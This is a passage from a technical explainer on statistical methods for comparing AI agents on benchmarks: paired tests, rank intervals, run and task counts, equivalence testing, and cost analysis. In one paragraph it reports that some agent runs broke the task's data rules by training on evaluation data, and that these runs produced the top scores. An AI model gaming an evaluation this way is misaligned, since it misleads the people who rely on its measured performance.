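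The leading agents mostly solve the same tasks. Liu and colleagues compared pairs of agents and calculated the share of the weaker agent's solved tasks that the stronger one also solved. Among the 16 agents that solved at least 370 tasks, the median share was 93.5%. It would have been 77.4% if each agent's successes had been spread randomly across the tasks.

They then applied the exact McNemar test to neighbours on each leaderboard, using the top thirty where there were that many.

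| Version | Tasks | Spread from first to last, in points | Neighbouring pairs with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 500 | 8.8 | 0 of 29 |
| Lite | 299 | 21.1 | 0 of 29 |
| Multimodal | 301 | 18.3 | 0 of 11 |
| Test | 2,294 | 52.4 | 14 of 23 |

On Verified, the smallest of the 29 p-values was 0.545. Agents two to five ranks apart were not separable either.

The zero looks worse than it is because the agents' scores are so close together. Thirty agents fall within a range of 44 tasks, and the median gap between neighbours is one task. Two neighbours typically have different results on 61 tasks, and the exact test then needs a split of at least 39 to 22 to find a significant difference, a gap of 17 tasks or 3.4 points. No 500-task benchmark could separate agents this close, and each new submission near the top narrows the gaps further. The Test version does better partly because it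 has more tasks and partly because its agents are much further apart, with a median gap of 42 tasks. The audit can't show how much each of these contributed.

Dropping the tasks that everyone solves does not help separate neighbouring agents in a ranking. Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on only the 209 tasks where the top twenty had mixed results. The spread of scores more than doubled, from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but still no neighbours could be separated, because the test for comparing two agents already excluded tasks on which they agree. The Terminal-Bench team cited a similar crowding of scores as a reason for version 3.0, writing on its site that entries had condensed into a narrow range. The team responded with harder and more varied tasks, which can produce new disagreements between agents.

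Liu and colleagues are too pessimistic when they caution that, with only one run per submission, their tests omit run-to-run variation. The 61 discordant tasks in a typical pair already include those where one agent was merely lucky, and Wang's method likewise treats the scatter from single attempts as total noise. But one run can't show how much of the disagreement is luck, or whether something such as a memory limit raised or lowered the whole run's score.

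### Testing many pairs at once

Thirty agents form 435 pairs. If all thirty were equally good, a test at the 5% level would still flag about 22 pairs as different on average. Someone who scans the leaderboard and reports its most striking gap is likely to report one of these false positives. Two common corrections for this problem control different things.

Holm's method limits the chance of one or more false alarms in the whole set to 5%. It sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/K, the next with 0.05/(K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold. The comparisons before that one are significant.

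The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/K, the next with 0.05 × 2/K, and so on. The result with the largest p-value at or below its threshold is significant, and so are all results with smaller p-values.

| p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
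| 0.011 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| 0.045 | 0.0250 | 0.04 |
| 0.300 | 0.0500 | 0.05 |

Without a correction, four of these five results are significant. Three remain significant under Benjamini–Hochberg and two under Holm. Holm's guarantee holds no matter how the tests depend on each other, which is useful here because every agent appears in many pairs. The basic Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires the tests to be independent or related in certain ways.

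In the audit, 194 of the 435 pairs on Verified were separable before correction, and 41 were after Holm's correction. 194 is far too many to be mostly chance, so the leaderboard does contain information about order, though little about the order of agents ranked next to each other. The 41 are the pairs to cite if even one false claim would be a serious problem.

The correction should be stricter the more comparisons you were prepared to report. If you had narrowed the choice to A and B before looking at any results, the p-value of 0.007 needs no correction. If you picked them because they had the largest gap among 29 neighbouring pairs, the difference is not significant, because 0.007 is above Holm's first threshold of 0.05/29 = 0.0017. Kotawala recommends declaring the set of comparisons before calculating any p-values.

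Liu and colleagues also tested whether a harness helps one model more than another. For each of nine combinations of two harnesses and two models, they took the gap between the harnesses with one model, subtracted the gap with the other model, and resampled the 500 tasks. Six of the nine differences remained significant after they applied Holm's method. The harness epam-ai-run beat SWE-agent by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by only 51 with Claude 4 Sonnet, and whether it ranked above or below a third harness, Agentless, depended on the model. Different teams built these agents, so differences in effort and tuning could explain part of the result.

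### "Not separable" is not "equivalent"

The analysis of public Terminal-Bench 2.0 results that found ICCs of 0.5 to 0.8 also compared all 325 pairs of its 26 agents, resampling whole tasks and applying the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Of the 25 pairs of agents next to each other in the ranking, 24 could not be separated. Among all 325 pairs, about 75 (23%) could not be separated.

The analysis described those 23% as statistically equivalent, but a large p-value doesn't show that. With 89 tasks, the data usually can't rule out a difference of several points. In the Terminal-Bench 2.1 example above, even a correlation of 0.9 left a margin of 4.3 points, so if one agent were truly 3 points better, the difference would often not be statistically significant. Showing that two agents are equivalent requires first choosing the largest difference you would ignore, then ruling out anything larger.

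The same analysis attributed the lack of separation to the small number of tasks, since agents were fairly consistent from trial to trial. That explanation is right for single scores but only partly right for pairs, because with an ICC of 0.6, run-to-run noise still accounts for most of the margin of error on a paired difference, even after five trials. The results also predate the task changes in version 2.1.

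Two agents that are "not separable" are not necessarily equal. The first of three agents can be separable from the third even when neither is separable from the second. Suppose three agents solve 390, 378 and 366 of 500 tasks, and every pair disagrees on 60 tasks. Under McNemar's test at the 5% level, the 12-task gaps between the first and second and between the second and third are not significant, but the 24-task gap between the first and third is.

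| Pair | Split of the discordant tasks | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 390 against 378 | 36 to 24 | 0.16 |
| 378 against 366 | 36 to 24 | 0.16 |
| 390 against 366 | 42 to 18 | 0.003 |

The middle agent cannot be distinguished from either of the others, but the top agent is clearly better than the bottom one. Sorting the three into groups of equals will therefore either put the top and bottom agents together or separate the middle agent from one it cannot be distinguished from.

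### Tiers and rank intervals

Liu and colleagues sorted the top thirty agents into tiers. They went down the ranking and put each agent in the current tier unless McNemar's test found a significant difference between it and the tier's leader, in which case it started a new tier. This produced three tiers: 8 agents with 382 to 396 solved tasks, 12 with 362 to 378, and 10 with 352 to 359. Using Holm-corrected p-values produced only two tiers, of 19 and 11 agents.

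Two or three tiers are a fairer summary than thirty ranks, but the boundaries between them mean very little. The last agent in the top tier and the first in the middle tier are four tasks apart, and the test doesn't detect a difference between them. The agent with 378 tasks is one tier down only because the rule compares it with the leader, not with the agent just above it. Liu and colleagues call the tiers descriptive and say that agents in the same tier aren't necessarily equal.

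A rank interval avoids these edges by giving each agent its own range of plausible ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, build it by counting. For each agent among M:

1. Test it against each of the other M − 1 agents with a paired test, once for being worse and once for being better.
2. Apply Holm's method to each of those two sets of one-sided p-values, at 2.5%.
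3. Its best plausible rank is 1 plus the number of agents that are significantly better.
4. Its worst plausible rank is M minus the number of agents that are significantly worse.

(They count ranks up from the worst model, but the steps here use 1 for the best.) In the three-agent example, the top agent gets ranks 1 to 2, the middle one 1 to 3 and the bottom one 2 to 3, so the middle agent doesn't have to be assigned to a group.

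The method guarantees 95% coverage for each agent's interval separately, not for all the intervals at once. The guarantee also doesn't hold for the interval of an agent picked because it topped the table, since that choice favours agents that were lucky.

Rank intervals are most needed when scores are close, but one simple way to compute them is unreliable when agents have the same true score. The method is to resample the tasks, rank the agents each time and report the middle 95% of each agent's ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini tested this in simulations with known true ranks. Coverage was 98% when every model had a different true score but fell to 66% when some models were tied, while the counting method stayed at 98%. Resampling starts from the observed scores, so an accidental gap between two equal agents carries over into most of the samples.

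Rank intervals don't show how far apart the agents' scores are. An agent ranked 1 to 8 could be half a point or three points behind the leader, so a leaderboard should print rank intervals next to the scores.

### When nobody publishes the per-task results

In a paired comparison, the totals alone don't determine whether the difference between two agents is statistically significant. Suppose A solves 380 of 500 tasks and B solves 360. If A solved every task that B solved, there are 20 discordant tasks, all in A's favour, and the p-value is 0.000002. If instead every task was solved by at least one of them, there are 260 discordant tasks, split 140 to 120, and the p-value is 0.24.

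The run-to-run margins are enough to compare the two agents on the benchmark's own tasks. For a claim about tasks beyond the benchmark, a reader can start with an unpaired test that accounts for the choice of tasks. This is safe as long as the two agents tend to do worse on the same tasks, because a difference that is significant without pairing would then also be significant with it.

If the unpaired test is inconclusive, Wang offers a rule of thumb for agents with similar scores and one trial per task: the paired standard error of the difference is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one score,

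SE of the difference ≈ √( p(1 − p) / n )

For A and B, this rule gives a standard error of 1.9 points, so the 4-point gap has a p-value of about 0.04. The true paired standard error was 1.4 points, so the rule was too cautious. It would also be too cautious for most close pairs at the top of SWE-bench Verified, where 61 discordant tasks imply a standard error of about 1.6 points.

The rule assumes that both agents have the same success rate on each task and an ICC of one half. All the noise in the difference then comes from run-to-run variation, which is smaller for agents with a higher ICC. Agents that are good at different tasks have a noisier difference than the rule predicts.

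A better estimate comes from similar agents on the same benchmark. A company that announces a new score on SWE-bench Verified may not release its per-task results, but the audit's figure of 61 discordant tasks suggests that a rival needs a lead of about 17 tasks. Miller asks authors to spare readers this guesswork by publishing each pairwise difference with its standard error and the correlation between the two sets of scores. From the correlation r and the two standard errors, each of which must include the choice of tasks, a reader can calculate

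SE of the difference = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂ )

These estimates are good enough to compare Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores from Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro is first with 67.2%, and GPT-6.2 Astra is third with 64.1%. Both scores are consistent with three trials on each of the 66 tasks. Under Wang's model, three trials divide the variance by three, and the margin for the difference is 6.6 points. If the agents are more consistent, with an ICC of 0.8, the margin falls to 4.2 points. Both margins assume that exactly the same tasks are hard for both agents, and any difference in which tasks are hard would add noise. The 3.1-point gap is smaller than either margin, so the scores don't establish which agent is better.

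## How many tasks and runs a difference needs, and how to show that two agents are equal

A gap that isn't statistically significant can mean that the two agents are about equally good, that they differ by too little to matter, or that there is too little data to tell. The comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with GPT-6.2 Astra has too little data. Even with the smaller of the two margins, Kimi K3.1 Pro could be anywhere from 1 point worse to 7 points better.

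Small test sets often give inconclusive results. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) tests add-on controllers meant to make agents more reliable, using 60 tasks per benchmark. To reach significance, the exact paired test needs at least six tasks whose outcomes differ with and without the controller, all in the controller's favour, so the smallest gain it could detect is 10 points. A controller that truly improved 5% of tasks would reach significance only 7.9% of the time, and detecting it reliably would take 157 tasks.

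A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, four models had significantly different scores in the two languages, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, well within the 10 points that the evaluators treated as unimportant. On a coding leaderboard, a difference of 4.8 points would matter a great deal.

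### Runs needed on a fixed set of tasks

A test's power is the chance that it detects a true difference of a given size. Evaluators usually aim for 80%, and they can calculate before they start how many runs this requires.

With n runs per agent and the same SD for both, the standard error of the difference is SD × √(2/n). At the 5% level, the observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, the observed gap would fall short half the time. To clear the threshold 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

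difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × SD × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives

runs per agent = 2 × 2.80² × SD² / difference² ≈ 15.7 × SD² / difference²

Bjarnason and colleagues used this formula for the lowest, median and highest SDs in their SWE-bench Verified experiment:

| True difference | SD 0.7 points | SD 1.5 points | SD 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
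| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

For the middle column, 15.7 × 1.5² / 2² is 8.8, which rounds up to 9 runs. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs, or 36. Raising the power to 95% would take 15 runs instead of 9.

The smallest entries are too low because the formula treats the SD as known. Evaluators who estimate the SD from the same runs need the larger t multiplier, which raises the 9 to 10 and the 2 to 4. One run per agent gives no SD. An SD from a short pilot is also unreliable for planning. After three runs, the true SD could be half the estimate or six times as large. The formula squares the SD, so the number of runs needed could be a quarter of the planned number or almost forty times as many.

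The formula also applies only to a fixed set of tasks, so even a thousand runs on SWE-bench Verified could not establish that the agent with the higher score there would also lead on 500 other tasks.

### Fifty-two runs of each agent

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Eduardo Ariño de la Rubia and Szilard Pafka made 584 runs on a single machine-learning task. The agent gets a working program that predicts which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late, and it edits the training code to improve the predictions. The score is the AUC, the chance that the finished model ranks a late flight above an on-time one, measured on a million flights the agent never sees. The starting code scores 0.7148.

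The first 116 runs covered six harnesses on six models, mostly with three runs per pairing. On four of the six models, the gap between the best and worst harness was about as large as the gap between the best and worst run of a single harness. The main study then ran three harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models, 52 times per pairing. The last 156 runs used the same three harnesses with a larger model.

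In the main study, the six average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The typical SD between runs of the same agent was larger, at 0.0107. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then took pairs of agents that used the same model and compared their averages over every possible set of three runs from each. The weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time, depending on the pair.

They estimated the number of runs needed with the same power formula, rounding 15.7 up to 16.

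| Comparison | Difference in AUC | Runs per agent |
|---|---|---|
| larger model against smaller | 0.0091 | 21 |
| two harnesses, larger model | 0.0067 | 39 |
| two harnesses, smaller model | 0.0039 | 113 |

The two harness rows use the widest gap found with each model. Choosing that gap after seeing the results makes the numbers look better than they should, and closer pairs would need more runs.

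The gain from the larger model was 7.1 standard errors from zero, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet if you ran each model once, the smaller one would still do better 28% of the time. The gain was 0.0152 with pi, but only 0.0067 with Hermes and 0.0055 with OpenCode.

These results come from one task. A benchmark averages over many tasks, which cancels much of the noise, so the study doesn't show that SWE-bench Verified needs 113 runs. It is a better guide for a team that cares about one recurring job, but even then the measured differences may not hold on new data. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the same programs on flights from the following year, only a third of the improvement over the starting code remained. The spread between agents shrank to 0.0021 and the SD to 0.0060, which made the agents even harder to tell apart.

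### Tasks needed for a wider claim

When a claim extends to similar tasks outside the benchmark, the number of tasks limits how small a difference can be detected. Liu and colleagues calculate that a comparison on 500 tasks can detect a difference of about 8.2 points with 80% power, assuming a pass rate of 65% and independent samples for the two agents. Their audit of SWE-bench did not separate any of the neighbouring agents at the top of Verified.

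A paired comparison does better. If each agent makes one run on the same tasks, the number needed is roughly

tasks = 2.80² × share of discordant tasks / difference²

Two agents ranked next to each other near the top of SWE-bench Verified typically get different results on 61 of the 500 tasks, or 12.2%. At that rate, 500 tasks are enough to detect a difference of 4.4 points. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 1,060 tasks, and a 1-point difference about 9,600.

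It is easy to get the required number of tasks wrong with a standard calculator. In Kotawala's example, two agents have pass rates of 65% and 60%, and the correlation between their results is 0.30. The correct number is 1,028 tasks, but three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala tried lead to 515 if the user multiplies their unpaired answer by one minus the correlation.

Neighbouring agents at the top of the Verified ranking are much less than 3 points apart. Liu and colleagues took the ten highest-ranked pairs of neighbours and left out two exact ties. They calculated that the benchmark would need about 26,000 tasks of the same kind, 52 times its present size, for the typical remaining gap to reach significance. This estimate is based on a pair whose results differ on 54 tasks, of which one agent solves 28 and the other solves 26.

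New tasks would help more if one agent won more of the disagreements than the other. Suppose the agents still disagreed on 54 of every 500 tasks, but one of them won 60% of those. A 60–40 split becomes significant at about 96 disagreements, which takes about 900 tasks in total.

Both figures are too low for planning because they put the expected gap exactly on the threshold, so the test would still miss it half the time. For 80% power, both roughly double, to about 53,000 and 1,800. The larger figure is mainly a reason to stop ranking these agents, because a gap of two tasks is 0.4 points and few users would choose an agent on that basis. The smaller figure is useful only if someone can find such tasks, and choosing tasks for a benchmark because one agent wins them would be unfair to the other. Tasks that are new or harder in general avoid this problem, but nobody can know beforehand which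 agent they will favor.

### Dividing a budget between tasks and trials

With 500 trials per agent, you could run 500 tasks once each or 50 tasks ten times each. The next table assumes a pass rate of 75%, an ICC of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.9 between the two agents' success rates. Its last two columns give the smallest difference detectable with 80% power.

| Tasks × trials | 95% margin of one score, for tasks like these | Detectable difference, tasks like these | Detectable difference, these tasks only |
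|---|---|---|---|
| 500 × 1 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| 250 × 2 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| 100 × 5 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| 50 × 10 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

If only these tasks matter, the split between tasks and repeats makes no difference. For any wider claim, adding new tasks helps more than repeating old ones, especially when measuring a single agent. Miller shows this with tasks whose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A second trial of each task cuts the variance of a score by a third, four trials cut it by half, and more trials can never cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of tasks takes as many runs as a second trial of each task, but cuts the variance by half.

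*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports a similar result on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget for more questions and then for different wordings of the prompt.

A few repeats are still useful, because one trial per task can't show how consistent the agent is. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider an evaluator who has 880 coding tasks and can run 1,100 trials. They suggest running every task once and then running 220 of them, chosen at random, a second time. If the two trials rarely disagree, running more trials of the same tasks would change the score little, so the confidence interval can be narrower. They compared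 this design with 1,100 trials drawn at random, using recorded results from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. Their design gave narrower intervals on average for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. These intervals describe a fixed set of tasks and planned trials, so they leave out task-sampling noise.

A public benchmark has a fixed number of tasks, so it is practical to run every task once before repeating any. After that, the only way to add data is to repeat tasks. Under the assumptions in the table, the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 can detect a difference of 12.3 points with one trial per task, 6.8 with five and 5.0 with 25. With unlimited trials, the smallest detectable difference would still be 4.5 points.

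More tasks don't help with every question either. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examined how reliably 22 agent benchmarks rank agents, and how reliably they rank the underlying models regardless of harness. It measured reliability from 0 to 1, as the share of the variance between scores that comes from real differences. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for agents but only 0.15 to 0.84 for models, because most benchmarks included just two or three harnesses and some models did better in one harness than another. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the figure for models by at most about 0.10, so evaluators need more harnesses to rank models reliably.

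Neighbours on a leaderboard may still be hard to tell apart despite the high figures for agents, because those figures cover the whole range from weak agents to strong ones, which is easy to put in order. On SWE-bench Verified, Liu and colleagues found that a related measure was 0.994 for all 134 submissions but only 0.475 for the top ten.

### Cheaper subsets of tasks

A developer who changes an agent's instructions every day can't rerun a full benchmark each time. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) proposes a small fixed set of tasks for comparing two versions of the same agent. The tasks come from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks with four published trials per task for each of 50 model configurations.

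DeltaSelect looks for tasks where one trial says a lot about the full score:

1. For one task, draw one of the four published trials at random for every configuration.
2. Calculate how strongly these results correlate with the configurations' scores on the whole benchmark.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and keep the fifth percentile, a correlation that the task exceeds in 95% of draws.
4. Rank the tasks by this number and go down the list, taking each task that still fits the budget.

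It also replaces pass or fail with the share of the new tests that the agent's code passes, so a nearly finished solution gets partial credit. Only 22 of the 113 tasks reached a correlation of 0.50 in step 3, and only 11 did with pass-or-fail results.

As a check, Conn compared Claude Opus 5 at medium reasoning effort with Gemini 3.6 Flash at high, which are 20.3 points apart on the full benchmark. Their 898 published trials cost $3,063.63. Conn projects that running each once on nine tasks would show the difference and cost $113.08.

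That saving is less impressive than it looks, because the p-value is a projection from the published trials, not from a new experiment, and the same data were used to choose the tasks. It is also barely below the threshold, at 0.0473, so a real nine-task comparison would fail to detect this very large gap about half the time. Part of the saving comes from making one run instead of four, and Conn didn't test whether the selected tasks do better than random ones at the same price.

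In the case study, eight tasks were not enough to establish whether a smaller change helped. After 13 evaluations of successive versions of the instructions, the adopted version scored 42.4% and the original 36.5%. The difference of 5.9 points has a standard error of 5.9 points (p = 0.33). Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power would take about eight times as much data. Conn accepts that this result shows neither a gain nor equality, but argues that requiring significance for every edit would make development impractical. That is reasonable for a developer who can read the logs and see what an edit fixed. But someone who keeps tuning an agent on the same eight tasks may end up with one that does well only on those, so the final version still needs to be tested on others.

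### Showing that two agents are equal

The usual way to support a claim of equality is an equivalence test:

1. Before seeing the results, choose the equivalence margin, the largest difference you would ignore.
2. Calculate the 90% confidence interval of the difference.
3. If the whole interval lies within the equivalence margin on both sides of zero, the data support equality within that margin.

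The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure amounts to two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. Together they rule out that the first agent is better or worse than the second by the equivalence margin or more, with one test for each direction.

A typical pair of neighbours near the top of SWE-bench Verified differs on 61 tasks. One agent solves 31 of these and the other solves 30, so their scores are one task, or 0.2 points, apart. The standard error of the difference is √61 / 500, or 1.56 points. With a multiplier of 1.645, the 90% interval is 0.2 ± 2.6 points, or −2.4 to 2.8.

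- With an equivalence margin of 4 points, the interval fits, and the data support equality.
- With an equivalence margin of 2 points, the interval sticks out at both ends, and the data don't.

McNemar's test gives p = 1.0 for this pair, the highest possible value, but one agent could still be more than 2 points better on tasks like these. Grouping the tasks by repository could widen the interval further.

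The equivalence margin should be based on the decision at hand. A reader who picks a margin of 3 after seeing an interval of −2.4 to 2.8 has fitted the standard to the result. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points for a group of eight top-scoring models because the next group was 30 to 48 points away, and also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points. Someone choosing between two coding agents could ask how many points would justify the trouble of switching.

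Narrow equivalence margins are expensive. If two agents are truly equal, an 80% chance of showing it takes

tasks = (1.645 + 1.28)² × share of discordant tasks / equivalence margin²

With 12.2% discordant tasks, showing that two equal agents are equivalent takes about 650 tasks for a margin of 4 points, 2,600 for 2 points and 10,500 for 1 point. It takes more if the agents differ slightly, and no number of tasks is enough if the true difference is as large as the margin.

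*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) publishes tables of such requirements for compressed models, but they use 0.84 instead of 1.28. That would be right if only one of the two tests had to succeed. Because both must, the numbers in the tables give a power of about 60%, not 80%, and should be about 1.4 times as large. For MMLU and 2 points, the requirement is about 3,000 questions, compared with 2,164 in the paper.

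Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had an equivalence margin stated in advance. Equal totals are weak evidence of equivalence on their own, because gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out. In a larger collection of 1,707 comparisons, 145 had identical scores before and after compression, but in 128 of those the compressed model got a different set of questions right.

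Repeated runs can support a claim about a fixed set of tasks. Over ten runs at each of two temperatures, Devstral-2's average scores in nano-agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified differed by 0.3 points. The 90% confidence interval for that difference is −0.8 to 1.4 points, which is enough to conclude that the two settings are equal within 2 points on these tasks, but not within 1.

### Picking the best run, and adding runs until p is small

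Both calculations assume that the evaluator fixed the number of runs in advance and reported all of them. Reporting only the best run breaks the second assumption. With normally distributed scores, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 SDs above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 SDs above. At an SD of 1.5 points, a team that made ten runs and published the best would gain an average of 2.3 points without improving its agent. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym averaged 22.3% at temperature 0, and its best run scored 25.2%.

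The highest score may come from a run that broke the rules. In the main study by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 10 of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation, and those 10 included the seven highest scores. Keeping the best of several attempts is a good way to *use* an agent, provided someone checks the attempts first. Keeping the best of three raised the median result by 0.0081, nearly as much as using the larger model did, so a best-of-three score is comparable only with other best-of-three scores.

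Adding runs until a difference becomes significant is hard to spot, because the final result includes every run. Each time the agents are tested again with more runs, there is another chance of a false alarm. Someone who compares two equal agents after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 runs, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, will report a difference about 14% of the time, instead of 5% with a single test.

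Checking the results more often during a run of tests raises the chance of a false result. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked the results 200 times as the data came in. Ordinary 5% tests produced a false ranking in 30% to 51% of the simulations, depending on the test. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) did a similar exercise with records from game-playing agents, adjusted so that the true effect was zero. Stopping at the first favourable result led to a false claim in 61% of 2,000 cases, typically after only 59 hands of the game.

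The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs with the power formula and test once. Evaluators who want to keep looking can use an "anytime-valid" test, whose stricter threshold holds however often they check. In the simulation with six equal models, such a test gave a false positive 1.6% of the time. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) adapts the idea to leaderboards that keep adding full runs. The stricter threshold lowers power. On one set of leaderboard comparisons, Kotawala found that the threshold roughly doubled.

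A third option is to stop when the confidence interval is narrow enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends this when the aim is to measure performance rather than test a hypothesis. The rule doesn't favour either agent, since it depends only on the interval's width. An evaluator who wants to know the difference to within 2 points would add runs until the margin is ±2 points, then publish the result even if the interval includes zero.

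## Comparing costs, and weighing cost against quality

Costs need different treatment from pass rates. A trial can only pass or fail, which limits how much results can vary, but its cost can be any amount above zero, so a few long trials can make up much of the total. Cost also depends on the provider's price for each type of token and on caching, in which the provider stores input it has already processed and charges less when the harness sends it again.

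Agents whose pass rates are too close to tell apart can still differ in cost. In October 2026, Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.64% and GPT-6 Astra at 87.27% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, both run in Terminus 2. Each model made three attempts at each of the 89 tasks, so the gap is one success in 267 attempts. The average attempt cost $0.50 with Opus 5.5 and $1.34 with Astra.

### How much identical runs differ in cost

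In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using the OpenHands harness. For each model and task, they divided the cost of the most expensive run by that of the cheapest. The ratio averaged about 2 for every model.

The paper's abstract reports a much larger difference, with token use varying by up to 30 times between runs on the same task. Both figures can be right, because 2 is an average and 30 is the largest difference among 4,000 sets of four runs. The paper doesn't identify the task or model behind the 30, so the twofold figure is more useful for planning.

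Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, measured the same variation with more repeats on fewer tasks. The model Kimi K3 attempted five SWE-bench Verified tasks with 12 task descriptions and three levels of reasoning effort, 15 times in each combination, for 2,700 runs in total. The cost of repeats typically varied by a factor of 1.34. This is a geometric standard deviation, so about two thirds of runs cost between the typical amount divided by 1.34 and that amount multiplied by 1.34. The twofold ratio from Bai and colleagues implies a factor of about 1.4, so the two studies agree well.

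The spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to the average cost, so run-to-run variation in cost is easier to describe in percentages. When that variation is a factor of 1.34, detecting a 20% difference between two agents on a single task requires about 41 runs of each, while detecting a twofold difference requires about five.

Cost varies far more between tasks than between repeated runs of the same task. In Smékal's experiment, the median cost ranged from $0.11 on the cheapest task to $1.16 on the most expensive. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive task used about 7 million more tokens on average than the cheapest. One reason is that the harness resends the whole conversation to the model at every step, so each step costs more than the one before unless caching makes up the difference.

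### A paired comparison of costs

Suppose agents A and B each attempt the same 100 tasks once. A costs $1.20 ± 1.50 per task and B costs $0.90 ± 1.10, where the margins are standard deviations across tasks. A's bar runs from −$0.30 to $2.70 and B's from −$0.20 to $2.00, so B's bar lies entirely inside A's. Treating the two sets of costs as independent gives

SE of the difference = √( (1.50² + 1.10²) / 100 ) = $0.186

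The difference of $0.30 is 1.6 times its standard error, and p is 0.11.

But a task that takes A a long time probably takes B a long time too. If the correlation between their task costs is 0.7, the paired calculation gives

SE of the difference = √( (1.50² + 1.10² − 2 × 0.7 × 1.50 × 1.10) / 100 ) = $0.107

Now the difference is 2.8 times its standard error and p is 0.006. The 95% interval for A's extra cost runs from $0.09 to $0.51 per task.

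Because the standard deviations are across tasks, this interval applies to tasks like these and not only to the 100 that the agents attempted.

### Means, medians and logarithms

Both bars extend below zero, which suggests that the costs are skewed. If they follow a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithms form a bell curve), A's median cost per task is $0.75. A team that budgeted for 1,000 tasks at the median would set aside $750 and spend about $1,200. The total bill is the mean multiplied by the number of tasks, so the mean is the right figure for a budget.

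Medical statisticians faced this problem earlier, because a few patients account for much of the cost of treatment. Simon Thompson and Julie Barber argued in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000 that trials should compare mean costs, since a health service has to pay for every patient. Tests on medians, ranks or logarithms handle skewed costs better but don't compare mean costs.

A test on the logarithms of costs can make the agent with the higher total cost look cheaper. Suppose agent C costs $1 on each of four tasks and $11 on a fifth, while agent D costs $2 on all five. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean, which is $1.62 for C and $2.00 for D. By that measure C is 19% cheaper, but it costs $15 in total, compared with $10 for D.

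Taking logarithms is safer when both sets of costs have the same percentage spread, because the ratio of their geometric means then equals the ratio of their means. The spread is roughly the same for repeated runs of one task in Smékal's data, but it may differ between two agents across a whole benchmark, especially if one of them occasionally gets stuck and runs for hours.

Thompson and Barber recommended the bootstrap for comparing means of skewed costs. As with pass rates, the evaluator resamples whole tasks and keeps both agents' costs for each one. The interval can be longer on one side, as it should be with skewed data. With 100 tasks or more, a paired t-test will often give a similar answer.

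No method can account for expensive tasks missing from the data. If 1% of tasks cost $50 and the rest average $1, the true mean is $1.49, but a sample of 100 tasks has a 37% chance of including none of the expensive ones. The sample mean would be about $1, with a misleadingly narrow interval.

Time and spending limits also cut off the most expensive runs, and they may affect one agent more than another. Smékal first stopped runs after 60 turns. This most often cut off runs with the shortest task descriptions, because the agent needed more turns for them. When Smékal repeated the 112 affected runs with a limit of 120 turns, 108 finished successfully. The lower limit would have made the short descriptions look cheaper and less successful than they were.

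### Cost per solved task

A cheap agent that fails most of its tasks is no bargain, so some evaluators report

cost per solved task = total cost of all trials / number of successful trials

*Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) calls this measure cost per successful execution and uses it to test tools meant to make coding agents cheaper. The total includes the cost of failed attempts, and repeated attempts at the same task count separately.

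Suppose A solves 75 of its 100 tasks. Its cost per solved task is $120 / 75 = $1.60. To put a margin on this figure, an evaluator needs to know whether the failures cost more than the successes, as they often do. Bai and colleagues found that eight models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks they all failed than on the 230 they all solved. The increase was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about 2 million for Kimi-K2.

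If A's failures cost $1.98 on average and its successes $0.94, a bad sample of tasks both raises the total cost and reduces the number of successes. The errors in the numerator and denominator then push the ratio in the same direction. The table shows the interval under four approaches.

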